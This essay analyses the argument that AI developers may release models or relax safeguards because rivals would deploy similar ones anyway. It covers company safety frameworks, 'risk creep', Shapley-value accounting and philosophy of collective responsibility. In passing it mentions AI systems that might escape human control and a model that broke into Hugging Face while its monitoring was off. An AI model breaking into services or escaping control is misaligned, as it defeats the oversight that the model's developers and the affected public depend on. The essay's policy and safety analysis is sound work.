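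The definition is less exact than the subtraction used earlier to define marginal risk. In the example of 1,000 cases of lasting harm, the careful company could call its contribution relatively low because its systems were involved in only a fifth of the cases, or because its decision added only 10. The word "unavoidably" also matters, because a risk is not obviously unavoidable if a rival could remove it with better safeguards or a government could forbid it.

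If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis, it must add four things to the report:

- **The competition.** What it knows about how its current and future models, and its safeguards, compare with those of relevant rivals.
- **The use of the comparison.** How these differences affected its assessment of the risk.
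- **The benefits.** What, if anything, the world gains from its keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy.
- **Its advocacy.** What it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

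These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly. Anthropic also commits to saying when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role, and using the comparison does not automatically trigger external review. The policy requires external review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information important to judging the risk, or when the trust requests it.

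An appendix adds three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
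| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of the same kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor improves on one safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying |

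Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the case that matters most to the argument about rivals, in which Anthropic and one competitor both have highly capable models and the competitor's safeguards are poor. Anthropic is not in the lead in that case, and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. Since a revision in April 2026, the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and it now says that the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic would still decide for itself whether to pause.

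### Google DeepMind, Meta and others

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a sentence to its safety framework stating that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to Williams and colleagues, the company removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision about security. Under that provision, it may lower the recommended protection against theft if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This comparison is reasonable as far as it goes, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a similar one.

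Meta built the comparison into its framework of February 2025, under which a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies each had a model that was enough to make an attack possible, neither model would be critical, because the attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

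Microsoft and Amazon say less. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search. Those tools may or may not include other AI models. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a company to take open models into account when it decides how well to secure its own, but they are less sure it allows this for other safety measures.

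### Three things a company would have to verify

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues considered OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's earlier one, and set out three things a company would need to establish to lower its safeguards responsibly: that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own would not meaningfully increase total risk. They found that companies' frameworks did not explain how they would establish any of the three.

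Companies would have difficulty judging a rival's capability, since they have trouble measuring even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them. In 2026, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist told reporters, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

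Judging a rival's model is harder than judging one's own. The rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that are not comparable. Testing the model directly is also difficult, because a competitor testing a closed model usually gets the version with its safeguards on. When OpenAI measures its own models' dangerous capabilities, it uses versions that almost never refuse a request on safety grounds. Companies have sometimes evaluated each other's models by agreement, which might help.

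A company may not be able to tell what safeguards a rival uses. Developers keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and others may not be detectable from the model's behavior. Two companies could also achieve equivalent protection by different means, for example if one filters its data and the other trains its model to refuse. Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies have rigorous methods for judging their own safeguards, and without such methods they could hardly judge a rival's.

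Competitive pressure makes companies want to conclude that their own precautions no longer matter. A company may wrongly reach that conclusion, and so do too little, if it overestimates a rival's capability or underestimates the rival's safeguards.

Both steps are easier when the rival has published its weights. A company can download the model, train away its refusals and test what it can do, and so can anyone intending harm. The clauses are therefore more credible as a response to open-weight models than to a closed product whose workings the company has to guess at.

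The company must next decide what counts as a meaningful increase in total risk, and which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much, without causing one. The answer varies with the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, it depends partly on whether attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. For accidents, such as harmful health advice, total risk is likely to grow with the number of people using poorly protected systems.

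Williams and colleagues doubt the argument most when it is applied to systems that might escape human control. If one such model carried a 1 percent chance of disaster, a second could roughly double that risk, and the two might make each other more dangerous if both escaped.

A company has to be right at all three steps. If it had an 80 percent chance of being right at each, and the chances were independent, it would be right at all three about half the time.

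This uncertainty has opposite effects under the two main policies. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts about a rival before it lowers its safeguards, so the safeguards stay if it cannot find out enough. Under Anthropic's appendix, the company's promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so they may not apply if it cannot find out enough. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will have to rely on its best judgment rather than such evidence.

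### Harms too small for the policies

The companies wrote these clauses for catastrophes. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's clause is about existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. One death after bad medical advice, or the publication of one person's medical records, is far below either standard.

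OpenAI's framework tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a lasting harm that is not severe falls outside it. Both companies say they deal with lesser harms in other ways, such as through rules on how people may use their products. The restrictions on comparing oneself with rivals do not automatically apply to those harms. Under these clauses, a company that excused a small lasting harm by pointing to a competitor would not have to announce it, get special approval from its board or remain safer than the competitor.

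For many of these harms, the argument is also weaker as a case for lowering safeguards than as a case for releasing a system. In the earlier example, the careful developer with 10 million users could prevent harm by drawing people away from a more dangerous rival. But if it relaxed its safeguards to the rival's level of three cases per million users, its total would rise from 10 cases to 30. The 20 additional victims were already using the safer product, and the rival's poor record would not offset the harm to them.

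A defender could answer that strict safeguards drive people away, since a chatbot that refuses too many medical questions may lose users to one that answers them badly. If the developer kept the stricter safeguards and lost 1 million of its 10 million users to the rival, the rival would cause 3 cases among those who left, and the developer would cause 9 among those who stayed. The total of 12 is still far below the 30 cases that would follow from relaxing the safeguards and keeping everyone. The defence works only if a large share of users would leave, or if the safeguards achieve little for those who stay.

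The argument that rivals would deploy anyway works better for deliberate misuse than for ordinary use. If one company's model refuses to make a sexual image of a classmate, the person asking may turn to another company's model, so the refusal may not spare the victim. A safe answer gives a patient with an ordinary question no reason to switch services.

Such claims are easier to check for smaller harms. Deaths, leaks and abusive images are more common than catastrophes, and a company could try to count how many involve its own product. It would still need similar figures from its rivals to show that they cause more.

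## When every release looks small and the total grows

Even if every developer correctly measured and honestly reported its marginal contribution to lasting harm, the public could still get a false picture. The level of harm against which developers judge each release may be rising, and their individual figures need not add up to the harm they cause together.

### A baseline that rises with each release

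Imagine that the AI systems of all developers together cause 100 cases of lasting harm a month. A new release raises that number by 10 percent, to 110. The next release, from the same company or another, adds 10 percent to the new level, which makes 121. After 12 such releases, the monthly number is about 3.1 times what it was at the start:

100 × 1.1¹² ≈ 314

| Release | Monthly cases before | Monthly cases after | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the start |
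|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 133 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 195 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 12 | 285 | 314 | 10% | 214% |

Suppose also that every developer releases a model only if it adds no more than 15 percent to the harm that already occurs. All 12 releases pass. If the rule had instead forbidden any release that raised monthly harm above twice its starting level, the eighth would have failed. The 15 percent rule also permits larger increases as the total grows, so the first release adds 10 cases a month and the twelfth adds 29.

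A developer can also pass the rule by splitting a release into stages. A model that adds 21 percent would fail, but two successive stages of 10 percent each would both pass. Small stages are useful in iterative deployment because they limit the damage from any one fault, but they also make it easier to pass a test that covers only the latest stage. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this, though developers would then have to agree on how to share the allowance.

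The 10 percent is an assumption, and some releases may well reduce harm, as the careful developer's did in the earlier example with 10 million users. The growth also depends on nobody improving society's defences.

### Risk creep

The developers in this example use a post-AI baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines what happens as companies shift from pre-AI baselines towards post-AI ones. Its review of safety frameworks found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It warns that the risk each model adds may look acceptable while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

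The paper recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it is unacceptably high. Stating the baseline is easy. In the example, it would change "adds 10 percent" to "adds 10 percent to a level that has already doubled", which a reader would take quite differently. Preparing to reduce the total is much harder, because somebody has to decide in advance how much is too much, and no company can bring the total down alone.

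The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has given a similar warning. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for small increases that each stay below a company's threshold but add up to a large one. It adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone. Suppose that after the fifth release, a careless company launches a model that raises the level from 161 cases a month to 300. A 10 percent rule would then allow the next careful release to add 30 cases instead of 16.

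A company may use different baselines at different stages of the same decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's June 2025 policy compared a model's danger before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, but let a rival's conduct affect which safeguards the company required. OpenAI's framework combines fixed and moving baselines in much the same way. Starting with a fixed baseline does not prevent risk creep if a moving one determines how much protection the model ends up with.

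Williams and colleagues describe the same gradual growth as a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies each weaken their safeguards a little. Each company may reasonably judge its own contribution small, and the growing total may escape notice, especially if no regulator or other body monitors it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that companies would notice by themselves. Of the companies it reviewed, only Meta committed to looking for new kinds of risk after deployment or to adding such discoveries to its risk models.

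Outside reviewers sometimes disagree about how much a company's policy has changed. Williams and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind narrowed its references to rivals in September 2025. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* interprets the revised framework as formally allowing the company to justify deployment by marginal risk relative to competitors, and lowers the company's score for defining its risk tolerance. It also criticizes the company for promising to balance safety with innovation without specifying a method.

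### Could a different baseline solve the problem?

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope in which developers come to accept increasingly dangerous models. It calls it inappropriate to compare a new model with every other available model, because some widely distributed ones already lack sufficient safeguards. It suggests comparing the model with standard tools such as internet searches, and looking at least for "substantial" increases in risk, meaning more than detectable ones. This would keep the careless company's model out of the baseline. But a comparison with the previous release could still miss many barely detectable increases in a row. At 1 percent each, 115 releases would raise the level as much as the 12 releases in the example.

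*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how an analyst can use a pre-AI baseline. The analyst breaks a threat scenario into several parameters and estimates each one for a world where nobody uses large language models, drawing on the frequency of similar events, past cases and expert judgment. The analyst then estimates the risk with language models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. Later AI releases do not change the baseline. The method applies less well to AI systems that escape human control, since that danger has no equivalent in a world without them.

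A moving baseline does not always let risk grow. The principle from European transport mentioned earlier also compares each new system with the state of the art, but it allows no increase in risk. If AI developers followed it strictly, every release in the example would fail, because each adds 10 percent. The comparison with transport is limited, however, because a new train often replaces an old one, while a new AI model may join those already in use, and a rule about the danger of each system does not limit how many there are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unresolved how to measure AI risk so that results are comparable and reflect accumulation across the industry.

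### Contributions that do not add up to the total

Even when everyone accepts the baseline, marginal figures can leave out most of the harm. An example from online debates about AI catastrophe shows how. It concerns a system that could kill everyone, a far greater harm than the lasting harms discussed here, but the same arithmetic applies to smaller harms.

Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a dangerous kind of system, independently of one another. Whoever builds it first has a 90 percent chance of building a harmful version. If the first version is safe, it prevents the others from doing harm later. The probability of harm is therefore 90 percent of the probability that at least one developer succeeds. With n developers:

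probability of harm = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Number of developers | Probability of harm | Points added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 |

If any one of the three developers withdrew, the probability would fall by only 2.88 percentage points, from 89.28% to 86.4%. Each can therefore truthfully report a marginal contribution of 2.88 points. The three reports total 8.64 points, which leaves 80.64 points unreported. Most of the danger comes from having at least one developer in the race, and each can say that the other two would be there anyway.

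Marginal figures can also add up to more than the total. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths may help an attacker more together than either would alone. Suppose that each model alone gives an attacker a 1 percent chance of success, but the two together give a 10 percent chance. Each model adds 9 percentage points if the other already exists, and the two figures sum to 18, which is more than the 10 percent chance that both models give together.

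A pre-AI baseline can also mislead in that case. If each developer tests its model alone against a world without AI, both will report 1 point, and readers may expect a total of about 2. An evaluator has to test combinations of models to find the real total.

### Dividing the total among developers

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a total among parties so that their shares add up to it. Each party's share is the change in the total when that party arrives, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could arrive one at a time.

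Three developers can arrive in six orders. Any given developer comes first in two of them and adds 72 points, second in two and adds 14.4, and last in two and adds 2.88. Its Shapley value is therefore:

(2 × 72 + 2 × 14.4 + 2 × 2.88) ÷ 6 = 29.76

The three shares add up to 89.28 points, which is all of the danger. Each developer's share is about ten times its marginal figure, because the marginal figure treats every developer as the last to arrive and the Shapley value does not.

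The shares are equal here only because the developers are alike. In the earlier once-only example, with one careful developer and four more dangerous rivals, the probability of harm was about 61 percent. Under the Shapley value, the careful developer's share of that is about 3.4 percentage points and each rival's is about 14.4. The careful developer's share is smaller because it is safer, but it is still larger than its marginal figure of 2 points.

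### What the defender can answer

A defender of the careful developer can accept this arithmetic and reply that a company's share of the total doesn't measure how much its decision would change. For example, if the company with 10 million users releases, there are 10 cases of lasting harm a year, compared with 18 if it holds back.

The careful company's Shapley value is nevertheless positive. If the company arrives before the rival, it adds 10 cases. If it arrives afterwards, it draws users away from the rival and reduces the number of cases from 18 to 10, a change of −8. The average of 10 and −8 is 1, so the method assigns the company one case of harm. If the company held back to bring its share down to zero, the number of cases would rise from 10 to 18. The rival's share is 9, even though no one uses its product while the careful company's is available.

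So a company that wants to prevent harm should look at the marginal figure when it decides whether to release. The Shapley value may help with other questions, such as how much each company should pay into a compensation fund. Whether it also measures moral responsibility is a separate question.

The defender's second answer is that a fixed old baseline makes a company answerable for harm it cannot prevent. By the twelfth release in the first example, monthly cases have risen by 214, but that release accounts for only 29 of the added cases. If its developer held back, the other 185 would remain. A fixed limit could even block an improvement. Suppose a thirteenth release would draw people away from worse systems and lower the monthly total from 314 to 300. It would still fail a rule against exceeding twice the starting level.

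The Frontier Model Forum also raises practical objections. A company that kept to a fixed standard could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and might be unable to maintain the standard without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, so part of any rise since 2023 may have nothing to do with AI companies.

These are good reasons not to judge a single release against an old baseline, but much weaker reasons to stop measuring how far harm has risen since that baseline. A government deciding whether to regulate the industry needs to know that harm has tripled, even if no company could have prevented the rise by acting alone.

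### Reporting both figures

Developers could publish both measurements, since they are useful for different decisions. Anthropic already promises to say when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little. In the example, the twelfth developer would report that its release adds 29 cases a month, or 10 percent, and brings the monthly total to 3.1 times its starting level. The developer could use the marginal figure in its own decision, while everyone else could see from the comparison with the start that small increases had added up.

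Companies could not easily produce the second figure alone, because they would need information about their rivals' systems. The figures would also need a common starting date. If one developer measures from 2021 and another from 2023, nobody can combine their results without knowing what changed in between. A regulator or a standards body could set the date, collect the data and look for harmful combinations of models.

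The larger weakness is that publishing the total does not by itself prevent any release. All 12 developers could publish the rising total next to their own 10 percent and release their models anyway, each correctly noting that holding back would make little difference. To prevent this, someone would have to set a limit on the total in advance and have the power to act as the total approached it.

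Tse and colleagues use a version of such limits for severe dangers. Their framework has "red lines", outcomes that developers should treat as unacceptable, and "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. Because a red line is defined by an outcome, it need not move when a rival releases something worse. Applying the idea to smaller lasting harms would require naming a number, such as 200 deaths a month from bad medical advice given by AI. Any such number would be hard to defend in public, which may be one reason to prefer percentages.

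The Forum mentions a milder possibility, in which developers commit to safety standards as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough about their safeguards to allow comparison. This could keep a company from falling below that baseline. But harm could still grow without any company breaking its commitment if models became more capable or gained more users while safeguards stayed the same.

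### Why it matters that the harm is permanent

Recoverable harm can fall again between releases. Suppose that each release adds 10 units of damage and that people repair half of all outstanding damage before the next one. The amount outstanding after each release is 10, then 15, then 17.5, and it approaches a ceiling of 20. In general, if each release adds an amount a and people repair a fraction f of the damage before the next:

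ceiling = a ÷ f

With lasting harm, f is zero and the total has no ceiling. After 12 releases, the recoverable damage is still just under 20 units, while the lasting damage is 120. Small increments are therefore much easier to tolerate when society can recover from them. As an example of recovery, Bengio and colleagues describe rebuilding computer systems from offline backups after a cyberattack. They also find little evidence so far on how well societal resilience measures work against harms from AI.

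If the 12 releases that each add 10 percent come a month apart, about 2,350 cases occur over the year, compared with 1,200 if the monthly number had stayed at 100. Even if the developers, alarmed by the total, then bring the monthly number straight back to 100, and the cases are deaths, the reduction comes too late for the 1,150 additional people who died. Preparing to reduce the total once it becomes unacceptable is reasonable for recoverable harm, but for lasting harm the reduction has to begin earlier.

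Open weights make even the monthly number harder to bring down, because a dangerous model stays in circulation. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set more conservative triggers in their tests before release, since they cannot rely on controls afterwards.

Publishing a dangerous model also has a lasting effect on the baseline for later releases. If a developer withdraws a dangerous closed model, evaluators can remove that model from the post-AI baseline, and later releases have to meet a stricter test again. A published model stays in the baseline because people can still use it, and every later developer can cite it as a reason why its own release adds little.

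## Who is responsible when the harm would have happened anyway

Once a rival has published a dangerous model, every later developer can offer the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. This excuse depends on step 5 of the defender's argument, the claim that only the harm a decision adds counts against it. Philosophers have disputed that claim since the 1970s with examples about weapons research, stolen food and poison. They usually stipulate that the harm will happen whatever one person does, so their dispute doesn't depend on forecasts about rivals. Courts have heard much the same excuse from railways and coal miners.

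### George and the other chemist

In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

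Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being it produces compared with the alternatives. By that standard, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. He is in the same position as the careful developer whose release draws users away from a more dangerous rival.

Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be the right answer. He rejected what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George refuses and the other man speeds up the research, that is the other man's doing. Williams also argued that people build their lives around a few deep commitments. Someone who had to drop them whenever other people's plans changed which choice had the best outcome would no longer be acting from his own convictions. Williams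 described this demand as an attack on the person's integrity.

A utilitarian could try to justify refusing the job by counting more remote effects, such as the guilt George would feel about taking it or the example he sets. Williams found this unconvincing. If taking the job is right, George's guilt is irrational, and a utilitarian has little reason to give it much weight. The example he sets matters only if it influences someone.

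The integrity objection applies more naturally to a company's employees than to the company. An engineer who thinks a release is wrong may have the same kind of reason as George to refuse to work on it, even if a colleague will do the work instead. A company has policies and a reputation, but it doesn't have a life that could be spoiled by betraying its principles. The objection also has to be weighed against the number of people at risk. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one of them himself, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian was right about that case. A developer that expects its release to prevent eight deaths could say that its position is closer to Jim's than to George's.

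### Stolen beans

Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) addressed the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." Glover observed that most people are not inclined to take this excuse very seriously, but that it is hard to answer for anyone who judges decisions by their consequences. He distinguished it from other arguments that a single act matters little, and examined each separately.

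Another argument is that each person's effect is too small to count. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl, and no bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice. The villagers still lose all their beans and go hungry. Glover concluded that someone who causes a hundredth of a noticeable harm is responsible for that hundredth. Each bandit takes a hundredth of a lunch from a hundred people, so each is responsible for the equivalent of one whole lunch.

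This example refutes the idea that harm disappears when many people share in causing it. It would apply to a company whose products each erode many people's privacy very slightly. But it does not refute the defence of the careful developer. In the example, a bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the bowls, whereas the defender claims that another bandit would take them.

Glover based that claim largely on side effects. He was wary of people who refuse merely to keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it, but he thought that those who dismiss refusal tend to overlook its effects on everyone else. Acts of moral independence, he wrote, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". This is still an argument about consequences, so it gives an AI company a reason to hold back only if its restraint affects somebody.

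### Trapped miners and two gunmen

Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that people often miscount the effects of what they do together. One of the mistakes he identified helps the defender, and another helps the critic.

It is a mistake to credit each person with a share of the total, and correcting it helps the defender. Parfit imagined a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform would provide enough weight to raise the lift and save them all. Three are already on their way, and you could be the fourth. You could also go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. The miners survive either way, so 110 people live if you go elsewhere and only 100 if you join. Counting shares gives the wrong answer because it credits you with saving 25 lives if you join and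 only 10 if you go elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to harm. When someone else is ready to take your place, what you should do depends on what would change if you stepped aside. A company would make the mistake Parfit described if it based its release decision on the 200 cases involving its own product in the earlier example, or on its Shapley value.

The other mistake Parfit identifies concerns overdetermined harm, which is harm with several causes, each sufficient on its own. Tomlin (2022) describes the puzzle as a case where a group appears to harm somebody although no individual act does. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If an act could be wrong only because of its own effects, neither person would have acted wrongly.

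Parfit therefore proposed that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, explains how this can fit a morality based on effects, since the effects that make an act wrong may be those of the whole set. He argues that one can accept the principle without holding that merely taking part in something is bad in itself, though he doesn't claim that Parfit was right.

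### Which set of acts

Without some limit, the principle would make nearly everyone guilty. If the two gunmen and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group of people whose acting differently would have prevented the harm. That group excludes Astaire, because the man would have lived if just the two gunmen had acted differently.

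Another of Parfit's examples shows how much this limit can exclude. X tricks someone into drinking poison that will cause a painful death within minutes. Y can save a third person's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned victim at once and painlessly. Y goes ahead because the victim is already dying. If X had not used the poison, Y would not have done this, and the victim would have lived. The smallest group is therefore X alone, and Parfit thought Y acted rightly.

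An AI company's place in the group accordingly depends on what it would have done if its rivals had held back. Take two companies that both publish a model with the same dangerous capability. If each would have published whatever the other did, they are like the two gunmen, and Parfit's principle applies to both. If one of them published only because the other already had, and would otherwise have kept its model closed, it is more like Y. (Y also saved a life, so the company would need a good reason of its own for publishing.)

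Outsiders can partly check a company's claim that it would stop if everyone else did. A company that says this should support enforceable rules that would stop everyone, and should be able to point to releases it delayed when no rival was close behind. If it lobbied against such rules, or published first whenever it had the chance, it could not plausibly compare itself with Y.

The claim also cannot be true of everyone. If two companies would each hold back after learning that the other had, either could prevent the harm by holding back visibly, so neither could say that the harm would have happened anyway.

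Parfit's principle fits once-only harm much better than accumulating harm. In the example of the developer with 10 million users, 40 percent of them would have used no AI system if the developer had held back, so about four of its ten victims would have been safe. Their harm was not overdetermined, because the careful developer alone could have prevented it. The defender can still justify the release by the greater number of other people it protected, but that is a trade between different people, and the harm to those four would not have happened anyway.

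### Can a group do wrong if none of its members does?

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson rejected Parfit's principle in *Which Effects?* (1997). He judges an individual's act by its own effects and a group's action by the effects of what the group does, so the two verdicts can differ. He has illustrated this with traffic. If every car on a crowded road is going too fast, the drivers together are doing something dangerous, but one driver who suddenly slowed to a safe speed might cause a crash. Each driver is therefore right to keep up, given what the others are doing.

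For AI, this would mean that five companies could together do something seriously wrong by releasing their systems, even though each made the right decision. Some people find that incredible, since no single company would have done the wrong thing. It is less strange when one thinks about remedies, because people would fix the traffic with a speed limit rather than by persuading a single driver to brake.

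The gunmen are a harder case for Jackson, because both plainly seem to have done something terrible. One explanation is that they meant to kill. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's view that an act's wrongness depends directly on what the group's acts bring about. It argues instead that people's intentions distinguish wrongful acts from permissible ones in these cases, and also affect who is liable to pay compensation. This view is more lenient towards AI companies than Parfit's principle, since hardly any of them intend the lasting harm their systems cause. But outsiders would have to work out what a company intends, and its own staff may disagree about that.

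Parfit's principle also leaves open how strong a reason it gives a company to hold back. If holding back would save nobody and would deprive people of something useful, a company might accept that it belongs to a harmful group and still think it should go ahead. Belonging to the group may matter more afterwards, when someone has to be held responsible for what the group did.

### Small chances of making the difference

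So far the harm has been certain to happen anyway. When it is only likely, consequentialists have another reply, which doesn't require groups at all. Shelly Kagan (2011) considered a shopper deciding whether to buy a chicken. The butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so most purchases change nothing, but every twenty-fifth one leads to a new order and the death of 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order:

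1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

On average, then, buying a chicken has the same effect as it would if the butcher ordered one bird per customer. Kagan thought this was true of collective harm in general, because at some point one more act must make things worse.

The same method applies to the careful developer with four rivals, whose decision to deploy added about 0.02 to the probability of a harm that can happen only once. If that harm would kill 1,000 people, deploying adds about 20 deaths on average. With ten rivals, it adds about 5. Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high, and a defender who treats 0.02 as zero makes that mistake. But once a rival has made the same capability freely available, under Kagan's method the next company has no reason to hold back.

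Julia Nefsky doubts that there is always a single act that triggers the harm. She argues that in some cases, enough acts together cause a harm although no single act makes anything worse in the way that matters. Consequentialism then gives no reason to avoid any one of these acts, though she thinks it should. In an AI version, a dangerous method might leak in overlapping fragments through thousands of answers from many companies' models, and there may be no single answer that made the method available.

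In a reply to Nefsky, the blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) maintains that such cases are always misdescribed. Either each contribution makes a very small difference or a few make large ones, and the average effect per contribution is about the same. Each answer that leaks a fragment would then either make the method slightly easier to reconstruct or have some chance of supplying the decisive piece. This seems right for many real harms, but it holds only if there is a fact about what each fragment adds.

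Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, raises a different objection to the calculation. Supply chains contain slack, and a store that regularly throws out unsold chickens may not change its orders because of one purchase more or less. If a purchase has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an order of 25 birds, its average effect is 0.0025 of a chicken. The average effect can therefore be far below a full share, and estimating it requires knowing how the particular market works.

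In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), Nefsky describes trying to understand individual responsibility when an outcome depends on whether enough people act in a certain way. Her own solution, proposed since then, is that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it won't make the difference, provided that the outcome might still fail because too few people act that way. On this view, one company's restraint could help to keep a capability out of circulation while it is still uncertain whether enough others will hold back. If the rivals are certain to publish, its restraint is superfluous. The defender's moral case therefore becomes stronger as the forecast about rivals becomes more certain, and a company that merely suspects its rivals will publish does not have the same excuse as one that knows they will.

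### Do competitors form a group?

Parfit's test covers the two gunmen whether they planned the killing together or never met, because it depends only on what would have prevented the harm. Other philosophers think blaming a group requires something more, and AI companies are rivals with no common plan.

Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that strangers can sometimes be jointly responsible for failing to act. If several passengers in a train carriage watch one man strangle another, and could easily stop him together, they are responsible for not doing so, because any reasonable person would see what was needed. She thought that when it isn't obvious what to do, they could still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide.

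Held's second claim applies to AI companies because it is not obvious what they should do about lasting harm. They can organise much more easily than her passengers could. There are few leading developers, they employ people who know one another, and several already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A company that says it can do nothing alone can fairly be asked what it has done to make joint action possible. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree among themselves, which partly excuses them, but they can still ask governments for common rules.

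In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally contribute to its joint project, even if their own contribution changes nothing. He discusses the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. Each took part in destroying the city, though none made a noticeable difference to the firestorm.

On this account, an engineer at an AI company shares responsibility for what the company releases, even if the team would have managed without her. But the company does not take part in its rivals' releases, and would usually prefer them to fail. Those releases look more like damage that people do separately, such as harm to the ozone layer. Kutz treats such damage as a harder case, with less basis for holding individuals responsible. The exception would be a joint project, such as companies developing an open-weight model together or campaigning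 together against a safety law.

### What changed, who is to blame and who should pay

People who argue about whether a careful developer is "responsible" are often answering different questions. They may be asking what its decision changed, whether it deserves blame, or whether it should compensate the victims. A developer can be responsible in one of these senses but not another, as three cases show.

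| Case | What the careful company's decision changed | Blame | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a dangerous capability that a rival has already made freely available | Nothing, if the two models really are equivalent | Mainly the rival, and the careful company too if it would have published first given the chance | The rival, or both if nobody can tell which model an attacker used |
| It and a rival publish the same capability at the same moment | Nothing, because the rival's model was enough | Both, if they could have foreseen the harm | Both |
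| Its release draws users away from a riskier product, with 10 cases of lasting harm instead of 18 | Eight fewer cases | Probably nobody at the careful company, if it took reasonable precautions | Arguably the careful company, to its own ten victims |

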